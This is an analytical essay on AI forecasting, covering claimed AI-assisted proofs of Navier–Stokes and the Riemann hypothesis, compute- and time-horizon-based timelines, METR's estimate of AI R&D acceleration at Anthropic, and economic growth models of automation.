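The Clay Institute's official description contains four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one settles the problem. Under A and B, flows with no outside force stay smooth, while under C and D, some smooth flow breaks down under some smooth force. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) notes that OpenAI claims to have proved C and D, and sets out criteria for a search for breakdown without a force. OpenAI's result would answer the prize question but leave open whether a flow can break down without an outside force.

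OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. The check took another 17 hours to prepare and run. Lean can confirm that a formal proof establishes the formal statement at the top of the file, but people have to confirm that this statement matches the original problem. If they want to rely on the written proof, they also have to compare it with the formal one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) reports that the Lean code proves a weaker version of one estimate in Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper.

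The result can still hold despite such a mismatch. Suppose a paper says that some quantity is below 1 and the Lean file proves only that it is below 10. If the later steps in the file need only the bound of 10, the final theorem still holds in Lean, but the paper contains a claim that nobody has verified. The objection is mainly to treating the Lean check as a check of the written paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* also cites a chatbot's agreement, which adds little to the objection.

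The dispute over credit bears on how much the AI found on its own. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had proved a related result about fluids just before OpenAI's announcement. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* reports that Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had pursued a direction it learned about from their work. OpenAI denied looking at their data and acknowledged that Buckmaster and Alpöge's result came first.

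### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge announced a bigger result on 20 November. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which for large enough *s* is the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + … and extends to other complex numbers. The function equals zero at the negative even integers, and the hypothesis says that every other zero has real part 1/2. If the hypothesis is true, the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be, and a simple formula predicts how many there are up to *x* with an error not much larger than √*x*.

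Alpöge worked with an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* summarises his account. He says he chose to start from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof uses a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. He says he replaced the technique with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and says that near the end it "far outpaced me".

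He released the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines of it. One day later, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics certified that the proof is correct. They had checked four things:

- The library's statement of the hypothesis, which number theorists had vetted, is the right one.
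- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed on their own computers.
- Two independent tools found that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly the library's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Two of the checkers come with a proof that they cannot accept a false argument, assuming that ordinary set theory is sound. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also looked for hidden assumptions, the easiest way for a Lean file to be misleading, and found only the three standard axioms. The communities certified the original hypothesis. Alpöge claims to have also proved the generalised version, on which many other theorems depend.

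### From a claim to a prize

The two results have reached different stages of acceptance. OpenAI's has a Lean proof, and the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said the problem had "apparently been settled", but the news agency AFP reported in November that mathematicians had yet to vet the result fully. The BBC reported in December that there was less confidence in OpenAI's result than in the Riemann proof, according to a summary in UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*.

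Mathematicians accept that the Riemann proof is very likely right without yet understanding why it works. James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields medallist, said he was "98 or 99 percent certain" of it, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. He has also said that no human fully understands it, and Alpöge says he has not mastered all of it. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, had worried in September that AI companies were producing answers without the insight that mathematicians often value more. Geekweek's *Wielkie odkrycie matematyczne z udziałem AI. Kto zgarnie milion dolarów?* reports that on the day of Alpöge's announcement, two researchers posted their own 940-page proof, which they had written over 12 years without AI. If their proof is correct, AI did not reach the result before people did.

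No one has received a prize for either problem. According to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*, the Clay Institute requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal and then two years of scrutiny, so it can't pay before the end of 2028. OpenAI has said it won't seek the money. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying that its rules date from "a pre-AI era". He has not decided whether Alpöge qualifies for the Riemann prize.

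LEAP's question is whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the problems, regardless of who gets the prize money. Alpöge's account describes substantial help. A quarter of the experts had put the chance of this happening by 2040 below 30 percent, and another quarter had put it above 81 percent. If the organisers count the Riemann proof, the Brier score will be 0.16 for the median forecast of 60 percent, 0.04 for a forecast of 81 percent and 0.49 for a forecast of 30 percent.

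These scores don't reflect how early the event came. If the chance of a solution is 60 percent over about 15 years, with a constant annual probability *f*, then 1 − (1 − *f*)^15 = 0.6, and *f* is about 6 percent. For an expert who said 81 percent, *f* is between 10 and 11 percent. Even the optimists would therefore have thought a solution unlikely within about a year of the survey, unless they expected most of the progress to come at the start.

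OpenAI followed its September claim with 722 more mathematical manuscripts in October, many of them with Lean proofs. These are weaker evidence for now, because OpenAI warned that the results without a formal proof could contain errors, and people will need time to work out which of the problems mattered.

### Drugs and biology

LEAP's experts disagree widely about medicine, which the median forecasts don't show. They forecast what share of sales revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040 will come from drugs discovered with AI methods available only after 2022. The top quarter said more than half and the bottom quarter said less than a tenth. Part of the disagreement may be about what "discovered" means, because a company could use AI to pick a molecule, rule out a few bad ones, or just search the literature.

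Development time is another limit. A new drug usually takes more than ten years to get from discovery to approval, so unless trials become much faster, most of the drugs that matter in 2040 will have to exist by the early 2030s. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a deadly scarring of the lungs. It had a candidate ready for further testing in about 18 months, but the trials that followed took years. In results published in 2025, from 71 patients treated for 12 weeks, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on a placebo. That is promising, but only larger and longer trials can show whether the drug helps patients live longer.

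Amodei knows about these delays and predicts great speed anyway. He expects powerful AI, by which he means systems smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and able to work for days or weeks alone, to pack 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. One of his arguments is that trials are slow partly because most drugs do so little. The statistics support him up to a point, since the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect:

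*n* ∝ 1/*δ*²

A trial of a drug with twice the effect *δ* needs only a quarter as many patients, but it isn't always shorter. To show that a drug prevents dementia for ten years, researchers need to follow people for about ten years, unless regulators accept an earlier sign, such as a blood test result.

His forecast is conditional on the arrival of powerful AI, and it will be hard to agree on when that happened. He wrote that it could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. An enthusiast might date it to the Riemann proof, while a sceptic would point out that Claude needed a mathematician to steer it. Even the enthusiast would have to wait until the early 2030s to judge the forecast.

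### Does machine checking explain the difference?

The forecasts put the mathematical results much too late and laundry folding too early. An obvious explanation is that a computer can check a proof in hours, whereas testing laundry folding requires a robot and a clinical trial requires patients. Automatic checking makes mass trial and error worthwhile. If each attempt independently has one chance in 5,000 of success, 10,000 attempts have an 86 percent chance of producing at least one correct proof. Without a checker, somebody would have to read through the 10,000 attempts to find a correct one. The agents on the Navier–Stokes problem shared their ideas, so their attempts weren't independent, but automatic checking offers the same kind of advantage there. Developers can also use automatic checks during training to reward a model for each correct answer.

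The explanation fails for some rows of the table. No program can reliably grade a history essay, yet AI wrote good ones about three years earlier than forecast, most likely because the internet holds so much prose to learn from. A computer can score *Angry Birds* perfectly, but people were still beating AI at it on the forecast date. The game attracted a small academic contest and very little money, whereas AI companies have reportedly spent tens of millions of dollars on computing for famous mathematical problems. Biology also had an early success in 2020, when the AI system AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods, after training on well over 100,000 structures that scientists had spent decades measuring.

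Being able to check results is one of several advantages, along with plentiful examples, heavy investment and failures with minor consequences. Mathematics now has all of them, while house wiring has few, because there's no large record of electricians' hand movements and a failed attempt can start a fire.

In a BBC interview reported in the Globes article *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, Bridson compared mathematics to a canary in a coal mine and said that scientific breakthroughs once thought decades away may come much sooner. He is probably right about sciences held back mainly by a shortage of ideas. The events of 2026 give much less reason to bring forward the dates of developments that depend mainly on something else, such as a ten-year trial or a city's decision to license driverless taxis.

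## Extrapolation from compute and measured performance

Forecasters can also calculate a date from measurements instead of asking people for one. Some estimate how much computation a human-level system needs and when a company could afford it. Others measure what AI systems can do and extend the trend. Both groups still have to guess, but they guess separate quantities, such as the price of computing, which other people can check or change one at a time.

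### Biological anchors

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the speed of computers with the brain's operations per second and predicted human-level AI by 2010. He later moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar reasoning around 2000 to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s, as the forecasting group AI Futures Project recounts in *AI Futures Model* (2025).

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually called "biological anchors", dealt with the computation needed to train transformative AI rather than to run it. She started from her colleague Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that the brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 arithmetic operations per second, though he thought anything from 10^13 to 10^17 was plausible. She assumed that a transformative system would need about ten times his central estimate.

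She used several comparisons, or anchors, to estimate the computation needed to train a model from the computation needed to run it. The lifetime anchor was the roughly 10^24 operations a brain performs by early adulthood (10^15 per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years), before adjustments for machines learning less efficiently than children. For the evolution anchor, she estimated that all the nervous systems in the history of life had performed about 10^41 operations.

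Cotra gave most of the weight to anchors between these two. She imagined a neural network of roughly the brain's size and estimated the computation needed to train it, using the observed relation between a network's size and the number of training examples it needs. Each example takes more computation if the network has to run for longer before getting feedback. Learning to manage a company, where results take months, could therefore need vastly more computation than learning to predict the next word. She gave three versions of this anchor about two thirds of the weight together, the lifetime anchor 5 percent and the evolution anchor 10 percent.

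A company can afford the training run once

*S* × *P* × *A* ≥ *C*

where *S* is the money it will spend, *P* the number of operations a dollar buys, *A* the factor by which better algorithms have cut the requirement since 2020, and *C* the requirement with the algorithms of 2020. Cotra assumed that *P* would double every two and a half years and *A* every two to three years. She expected *S* to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years until it reached 1 percent of US economic output.

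The median year for transformative AI was about 2050, and the chance of it by 2100 was about 80 percent, so this is one of the few models that cover the whole century. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because she had come to think AI might transform the world once it could automate AI research, even if it could not yet do much else. In a discussion in late 2023 she gave a median of 13 years, or about 2036, for AI that could do 99 percent of fully remote jobs.

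Cotra's assumptions about cost were too cautious. With a doubling time of two and a half years for algorithms, her assumptions imply that hardware, investment and algorithms together improve about 2.5-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the actual annual rates over the past decade at 1.5-fold for hardware, 2.5-fold for investment and threefold for algorithms. These multiply to about 11, which the paper rounds down to 10. A ten-billion-fold increase takes 26 years at Cotra's rate and ten years at the tenfold rate. The economist Tom Davidson kept Cotra's approach to the training requirement and added the effect of AI on AI research. His model gave a date of 2040 when he built it, and AI Futures Project reports that with newer data it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

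The estimate of how much compute is required is a much weaker part of the method. The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by 17 orders of magnitude, or 17 years of growth even at the tenfold rate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected in 2021 that little can be inferred from the brain's workload about what a computer needs, because the two work so differently. By most estimates, training GPT-4 already took more than 10^24 operations. AI Futures Project considers the method's record "surprisingly good", but Moravec's first predicted date proved wrong, and Kurzweil's and Legg's dates have yet to arrive.

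### The time-horizon trend

METR's time horizon measures AI systems directly instead of comparing them with brains. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) describes the original study, which used 170 tasks in programming, computer security and machine learning. METR timed skilled people on the tasks and ran 13 AI models on them. Models fail more often as tasks get longer, so one can fit a falling curve to each model's results and find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. That length was 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025. GPT-2, from 2019, solved no task that took a person more than a minute.

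Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks because no existing test was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude. The tasks range from single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds to research problems that take an expert eight hours.

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, then

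*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

where *H*₀ is the horizon at the start, *t* the time that has passed and *d* the doubling time. Take 16 hours as the starting point, roughly what METR reported for the strongest model it tested in spring 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long. Since 2^7 = 128, getting there takes about seven doublings.

| Doubling time | Basis | From 16 to 2,000 hours |
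|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's estimate for models since 2024 | 1.7 years |
| 4 months | Later estimates of the recent trend | 2.3 years |
| 7 months | METR's original estimate for 2019–2025 | 4.1 years |

METR originally forecast that AI's time horizon would reach one month of work, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Reaching that from 16 hours takes only 3.4 more doublings. Because the horizon grew so fast in 2025, it would pass one month in the first half of 2028 even if each doubling took seven months.

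A 50 percent success rate is too low for most jobs, and a higher standard gives a much shorter horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's horizon as 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50 percent success but 27 minutes at 80 percent. If that ratio holds, the 80 percent horizon reaches any given length 3.4 doublings after the 50 percent horizon does, or about 14 months later if each doubling takes four months. METR acknowledged that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, which involves ambiguity and other people. Second Thoughts argued in 2025 that the study provided little evidence about when AGI would arrive, except against the most aggressive forecasts.

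### Why the trend cannot reach 2100

A four-month doubling time means three doublings a year and 300 in a century, which would multiply the horizon by 2^300, or about 10^90. The calculation becomes absurd well before 2100. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon would exceed the age of the universe after 43 doublings, a little over 14 years.

The time-horizon trend might end while AI is still improving. An AI system that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite time horizon, even though its abilities are limited. For this reason, AI Futures Project expects the time horizon to double faster as AI approaches that level. Genewein and colleagues describe the more common pattern, in which growth meets an obstacle and the curve flattens into an S-shape. They add that nobody knows when obstacles will slow AI research done by AI.

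AI Futures Project uses the rule of thumb that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. The time-horizon data start in 2019, so the rule supports extending the trend to about 2033. The group says it "wouldn't dream of confidently extrapolating this trend for thirty years". Its simulations run into the 2050s and beyond, but it accepts that the risk of large errors rises with each additional year.

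### How the AI Futures Model works

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a model that adds the causes of progress to the time-horizon trend. It tracks computing power, researchers' labour and algorithm quality. The group runs many simulations with different values for uncertain quantities. It based some of these values on data and acknowledges that the rest are intuitive guesses.

The model follows AI research through three stages. The first leads to the Automated Coder, which replaces a company's programmers. The second leads to the Superhuman AI Researcher, which also matches the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill the group calls research taste. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers until it beats top experts at virtually every mental task, and perhaps goes far beyond them.

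The original version dated the Automated Coder from METR's time horizons. This required a guess about how long a horizon such an AI would have, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, asked whether one month at 80 percent success would be enough or whether it would take 100 years. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other methods. One extends AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, extends coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers:

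*u*(*t*) − 1 = (*u*₀ − 1) × 2^(*t*/*d*)

An uplift of 1 means AI provides no help, so subtracting 1 leaves only the gain from AI. Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift is 2, that the gain doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder requires an uplift of 20. So the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

A METR study had measured a current uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected a lot of help from AI were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 delays the date by only a year, to May 2029. Lengthening the doubling time from five months to ten moves it to early 2030.

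The doubling time came largely from surveys of Anthropic's employees, who may overestimate the benefit. If they exaggerate by the same proportion each time, the doubling time may still be accurate, but not if they exaggerate more each time. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026, which implies that the gain doubled every seven months. But they expected a 2.5-fold increase by March 2027, which implies a doubling time of 20 months. METR's staff, who know how often people misjudge such gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

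### Feedback from AI-assisted research

The largest disagreements concern what happens when better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Chips take years to design and manufacture, but a company can put improved software to work almost immediately. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI matches top researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's computing power could run the equivalent of millions of them.

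Good ideas also become harder to find. Economists summarise the balance with *r*, the returns to research effort, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient then supplies twice as much research labour. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because the extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty, and slows if *r* is below 1.

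In this simple model each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research, which would make each doubling take between 89 and 72 percent as long as the last. They calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if nothing else slowed it down.

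AI Futures Project's December model was less optimistic. In its median simulation, each doubling of research speed takes 20 percent longer than the previous one if only research taste improves, though the doublings get faster in 38 percent of simulations. In the group's April 2025 model, each doubling took about 70 percent as long as the previous one. This ratio is uncertain, and the pace of progress depends heavily on it. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take 26 years at the December model's median ratio and a little over three years at the April model's.

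Limited computing power may be the most serious obstacle to this feedback. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software improvements alone could not cause such an acceleration if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers do not yet know whether experiments have to grow this way. Long training runs and research tasks that are hard to automate could also slow the rest of the research.

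### METR's measurements at Anthropic

By autumn 2026 there was some evidence that the feedback had started. The most detailed evidence came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

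The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data include three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 and had not released. Infobae notes that Anthropic had reported 1.7 without the newest models.

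The result depends on how one analyses the data. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the 1.4 figure: Anthropic's older scores may be too low, which would make its later growth look too steep, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

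METR guesses that AI is causing about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. But companies also spend on staff, data and computing power for experiments, and the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, inferred an uplift factor of more than two from the eightfold rise in code that Anthropic's staff merged per day, but his colleagues disagree, and the inference assumes that code quality has not fallen.

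Anthropic said it removed most of METR's best evidence to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the redactions covered METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks and kept METR from explaining its more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the company had withheld exactly what is driving the speed-up because publishing it would give others a roadmap (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

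METR could publish its overall conclusions, and it listed important evidence that it could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. They still have to take METR's word that it saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, a conclusion in which METR itself has little confidence. The redacted evidence may not settle the question, since METR says much of it has several plausible interpretations.

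### The forecast of 10 November 2026

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, brought their dates forward sharply.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder (an earlier definition of automated coding) | 2027–2028 (model) |
| December 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2032 (model) |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) |
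| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 (all authors) |

The last row concerns a more advanced system than the other three, so the change is larger than the difference between the dates. In August, Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher was about 2030. The new forecast assumes that nobody substantially slows development on purpose. It gives a 35 to 65 percent chance, depending on the author, that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

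The move to later dates in December 2025 came mostly from corrections to the model, such as accounting for software progress getting harder as easy ideas run out. The November revision came mostly from METR's estimate. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI causes 80 percent of the increase, AI alone makes it 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7 times as fast. In the August model, an acceleration that large by November had less than a 4 percent chance, even with Kokotajlo's settings.

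Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure, which gave a median of February 2027. They also tried simpler extrapolations. The recent trend in research taste gave July or September 2027, Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated gave late 2027, and self-reported uplift gave mid-2028.

The rough agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because most of these methods rely on data about one company, often from that company. Filtering the simulations also treats 1.7 as a fact. On METR's own range of 1.3 to 3, with the same 80 percent share, the contribution of AI could be anything from 1.24 to 2.6. Suppose, for illustration, that METR would report a result like this in 80 percent of cases where the true figure is at least 1.7, and in 20 percent of cases where it is lower. Someone who had trusted the August model's 4 percent should then raise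 it only to 14 percent:

0.04 × 0.8 ÷ (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.2) = 0.14

Lifland and colleagues could reasonably reply that a surprise of this size is a reason to stop trusting the old model. The filtered simulations would then deserve less trust too, since they come from the same model. The authors could not establish why the model had been wrong, and they published quickly and warned of possible errors. The blogger thezvi, who also expects fast progress, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

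In August, all three authors allowed for much later dates. Lifland's 90th percentile for the Automated Coder was October 2070, so he gave a 10 percent chance that even coding would not be fully automated by then.

### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks such forecasts start from the wrong measurements. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, AI completes real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an increase he made to allow for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates from benchmark scores are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

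Part of the gap comes from how people measure a task's length. METR timed people with general skills, and an expert who already knows the project can be up to ten times faster. Correcting for a full tenfold difference would leave gaps of about fourfold and threefold. Naam knows about this correction and considers the remaining gaps important.

A constant gap would only push back the forecast dates, by about 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. His stronger argument is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. If this continues, exponential growth on benchmarks is little help in predicting when AI will be able to run a research project.

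Five months of company data warrants caution. Employees choose which tasks to give to AI, and they probably choose harder ones as it improves. Success at a given task length could then stay flat while the AI gets better. AI could also speed up research considerably by doing thousands of short tasks while people connect them. Kokotajlo and his colleagues had already said that performance on real work would lag behind performance on METR's tasks. By August they also preferred coding uplift to time horizons, so Naam's figures are weaker evidence against their current method than against their earlier one.

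METR accepts part of the objection. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. Anthropic could therefore be improving twice as fast on such tasks while AI progresses slowly on the messy ones Naam describes. The two sides also use data from different companies.

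Repeatedly testing models on a fixed set of messy research tasks would do most to settle the dispute. Outsiders would need to choose real tasks from inside an AI company, record how long its experts took, and give the same tasks to each new model with the same amount of human help. Keeping the tasks the same would remove the effect of employees giving models harder work. An 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes in October 2026 would grow to over two hours in a year if it doubled every four months, but to 32 minutes if it doubled once a year. The slower growth would make a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 look very unlikely.

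## Economic models and data on how fast AI spreads

Even if a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived in 2027, firms and public bodies would have to find uses for it, pay for it and reorganise their work around it before it changed how a hospital keeps its records or a builder wires a house. Economists study how much output rises once AI does part of the work, and how long organisations take to hand that work over to it.

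### The work that AI leaves to people

Suppose AI makes some of the tasks in a job instantaneous, and those tasks used to take a share *s* of the working time. If people still have to do the rest, each unit of output takes 1 − *s* of the time it took before. Output per hour therefore rises at most by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

Automating 80 percent of working time gives at most five times the output, no matter how fast the AI is. A fivefold rise over 20 years means growth of 8.4 percent a year, and over 40 years it means 4.1 percent.

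Automating the last tasks raises output far more than automating the first ones. If AI took over one more percentage point of working time every year, output per hour would grow by 1 percent in the first year, 5 percent in the 81st and 100 percent in the 99th. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use similar reasoning against the view that slow automation would spread the gains over too many years for growth to explode. They see roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. In the example, though, growth would stay below 5 percent for almost eighty years, so slow growth early on is weak evidence about growth at the end of the century.

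The AI of 2026 leaves people with most of their work. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) used two language models to rate almost 19,000 descriptions of work tasks, and the models' ratings agreed closely with human ratings of 300 of the tasks. Weighted by employment in 146 countries, the ratings imply that software agents could take over 35.2 percent of task time at least in part, but only 2.5 percent in full. Putting 35.2 percent into the formula gives a ceiling of 1.54 times today's output, and 2.5 percent gives a ceiling of 1.03 times. The first ceiling is too high because a person still has to do or check an essential part of most of those tasks.

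### Three growth models

The economist Daron Acemoglu multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates that about 20 percent of US tasks, weighted by their value, are exposed to AI, and that firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those within ten years. That makes 4.6 percent of all tasks. He assumes that AI saves 27 percent of the labour cost of each task, or about 14 percent of its total cost. Productivity then rises by

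0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

or about 0.7 percent over the whole decade. He leaves out any effect of AI on scientific research and makes no estimate for later decades.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) introduces a model of the whole chain from computer chips to economic output, which produces far larger numbers. Spending on chips and research increases computing power, and AI trained with more computing power can do more tasks. Companies then run many copies of it as "digital workers", and part of the extra output pays for more chips. Unlike the human workforce, which grows slowly, this digital workforce can grow as fast as companies can build and improve computers. Epoch AI's researchers assume that AI will eventually be able to do every task, even physical work, without needing robots. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that economic growth in this model can exceed 20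 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks.

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, thinks AI may well speed up growth but expects bottlenecks, which he calls weak links, to delay most of the gains. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he notes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He also points out that we have 100 million times as many transistors on our desks as people had in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive.

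He and Christopher Tonetti built a model around this idea. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. At that rate, the ratio between the two doubles about every 23 years, so an economy gains by moving tasks from people to machines. Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by the pair, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes about half of past growth to such automation. Jones and Tonetti call their figures preliminary. An earlier abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) reproduces, gave a gap of at least 5 points on a slightly different measure.

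| Model | Tasks that AI takes over | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | About 5 percent within ten years | Productivity 0.7 percent higher after ten years |
| GATE | Most within two decades, eventually all | Growth above 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks |
| Jones and Tonetti | A rising share, at a pace based on US history | Output about 4 percent higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps visible after 2100 |

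The results for Jones and Tonetti's model come from a critical essay, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). Of the three models, only theirs has a headline result for the next century.

### Which assumption matters most

The models differ in how many tasks AI takes over, how cheaply it does them, and how badly the remaining tasks hold back output. We can vary these one at a time. The formula 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) describes the strictest bottleneck, in which every product needs all its tasks in fixed proportions. In the technical paper on *GATE*, the bottleneck is softer. If *x* is the amount of work done on a task, by people and AI together, the total labour input is

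*G* = (average of *x*^*ρ* over all tasks)^(1/*ρ*)

The number *ρ* is negative, and the further it is below zero, the less an abundance of work on one task can make up for a shortage on another. If AI supplies unlimited work on a share *s* of the tasks and people move to the others, *G* grows by a factor of (1 − *s*)^(1/*ρ* − 1). This factor approaches the strict formula as *ρ* becomes more negative. Epoch AI sets *ρ* to −0.65 by default.

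| Share of tasks | AI saves 27% of labour, strict bottleneck | AI does them at no cost, strict bottleneck | AI does them at no cost, GATE's bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| 30% | 1.09 | 1.43 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 1.28 | 5 | 59 |

The figures are multiples of today's output per hour or, in the last column, of today's labour input. They leave out the extra buildings and machines that higher output would need.

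If AI takes over 4.6 percent of tasks, Acemoglu's figure, the gain stays small even if AI costs nothing and the bottleneck is soft. If it takes over 80 percent and is free, the gain is fivefold even under the strictest bottleneck. The share of tasks that AI takes over within the forecast period therefore accounts for most of the difference between Acemoglu and Epoch AI. Cost is the second most important factor, since taking over 80 percent of tasks achieves little if AI saves only a quarter of the labour in each. The strength of the bottleneck makes an enormous difference only when AI already does most of the work.

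The assumed pace of automation also seems to explain much of the difference between GATE's forecasts and Jones's. Both models have bottlenecks, but Jones and Tonetti fit theirs to US data since the 1950s, a period when machines took over tasks slowly. According to Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then, mainly because he expects automation to come sooner.

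Potlogea and Ho do not believe all of GATE's numbers either. With the default settings, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely, and the optimal investment in AI in 2025 is $25 trillion. They added cautious investors, developers who capture only part of the benefit of their research, and workers who cannot switch to other tasks. Growth still reached 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks. They conclude only that nobody should put the chance of growth above 30 percent a year by the end of the century below 1 percent or above 99 percent.

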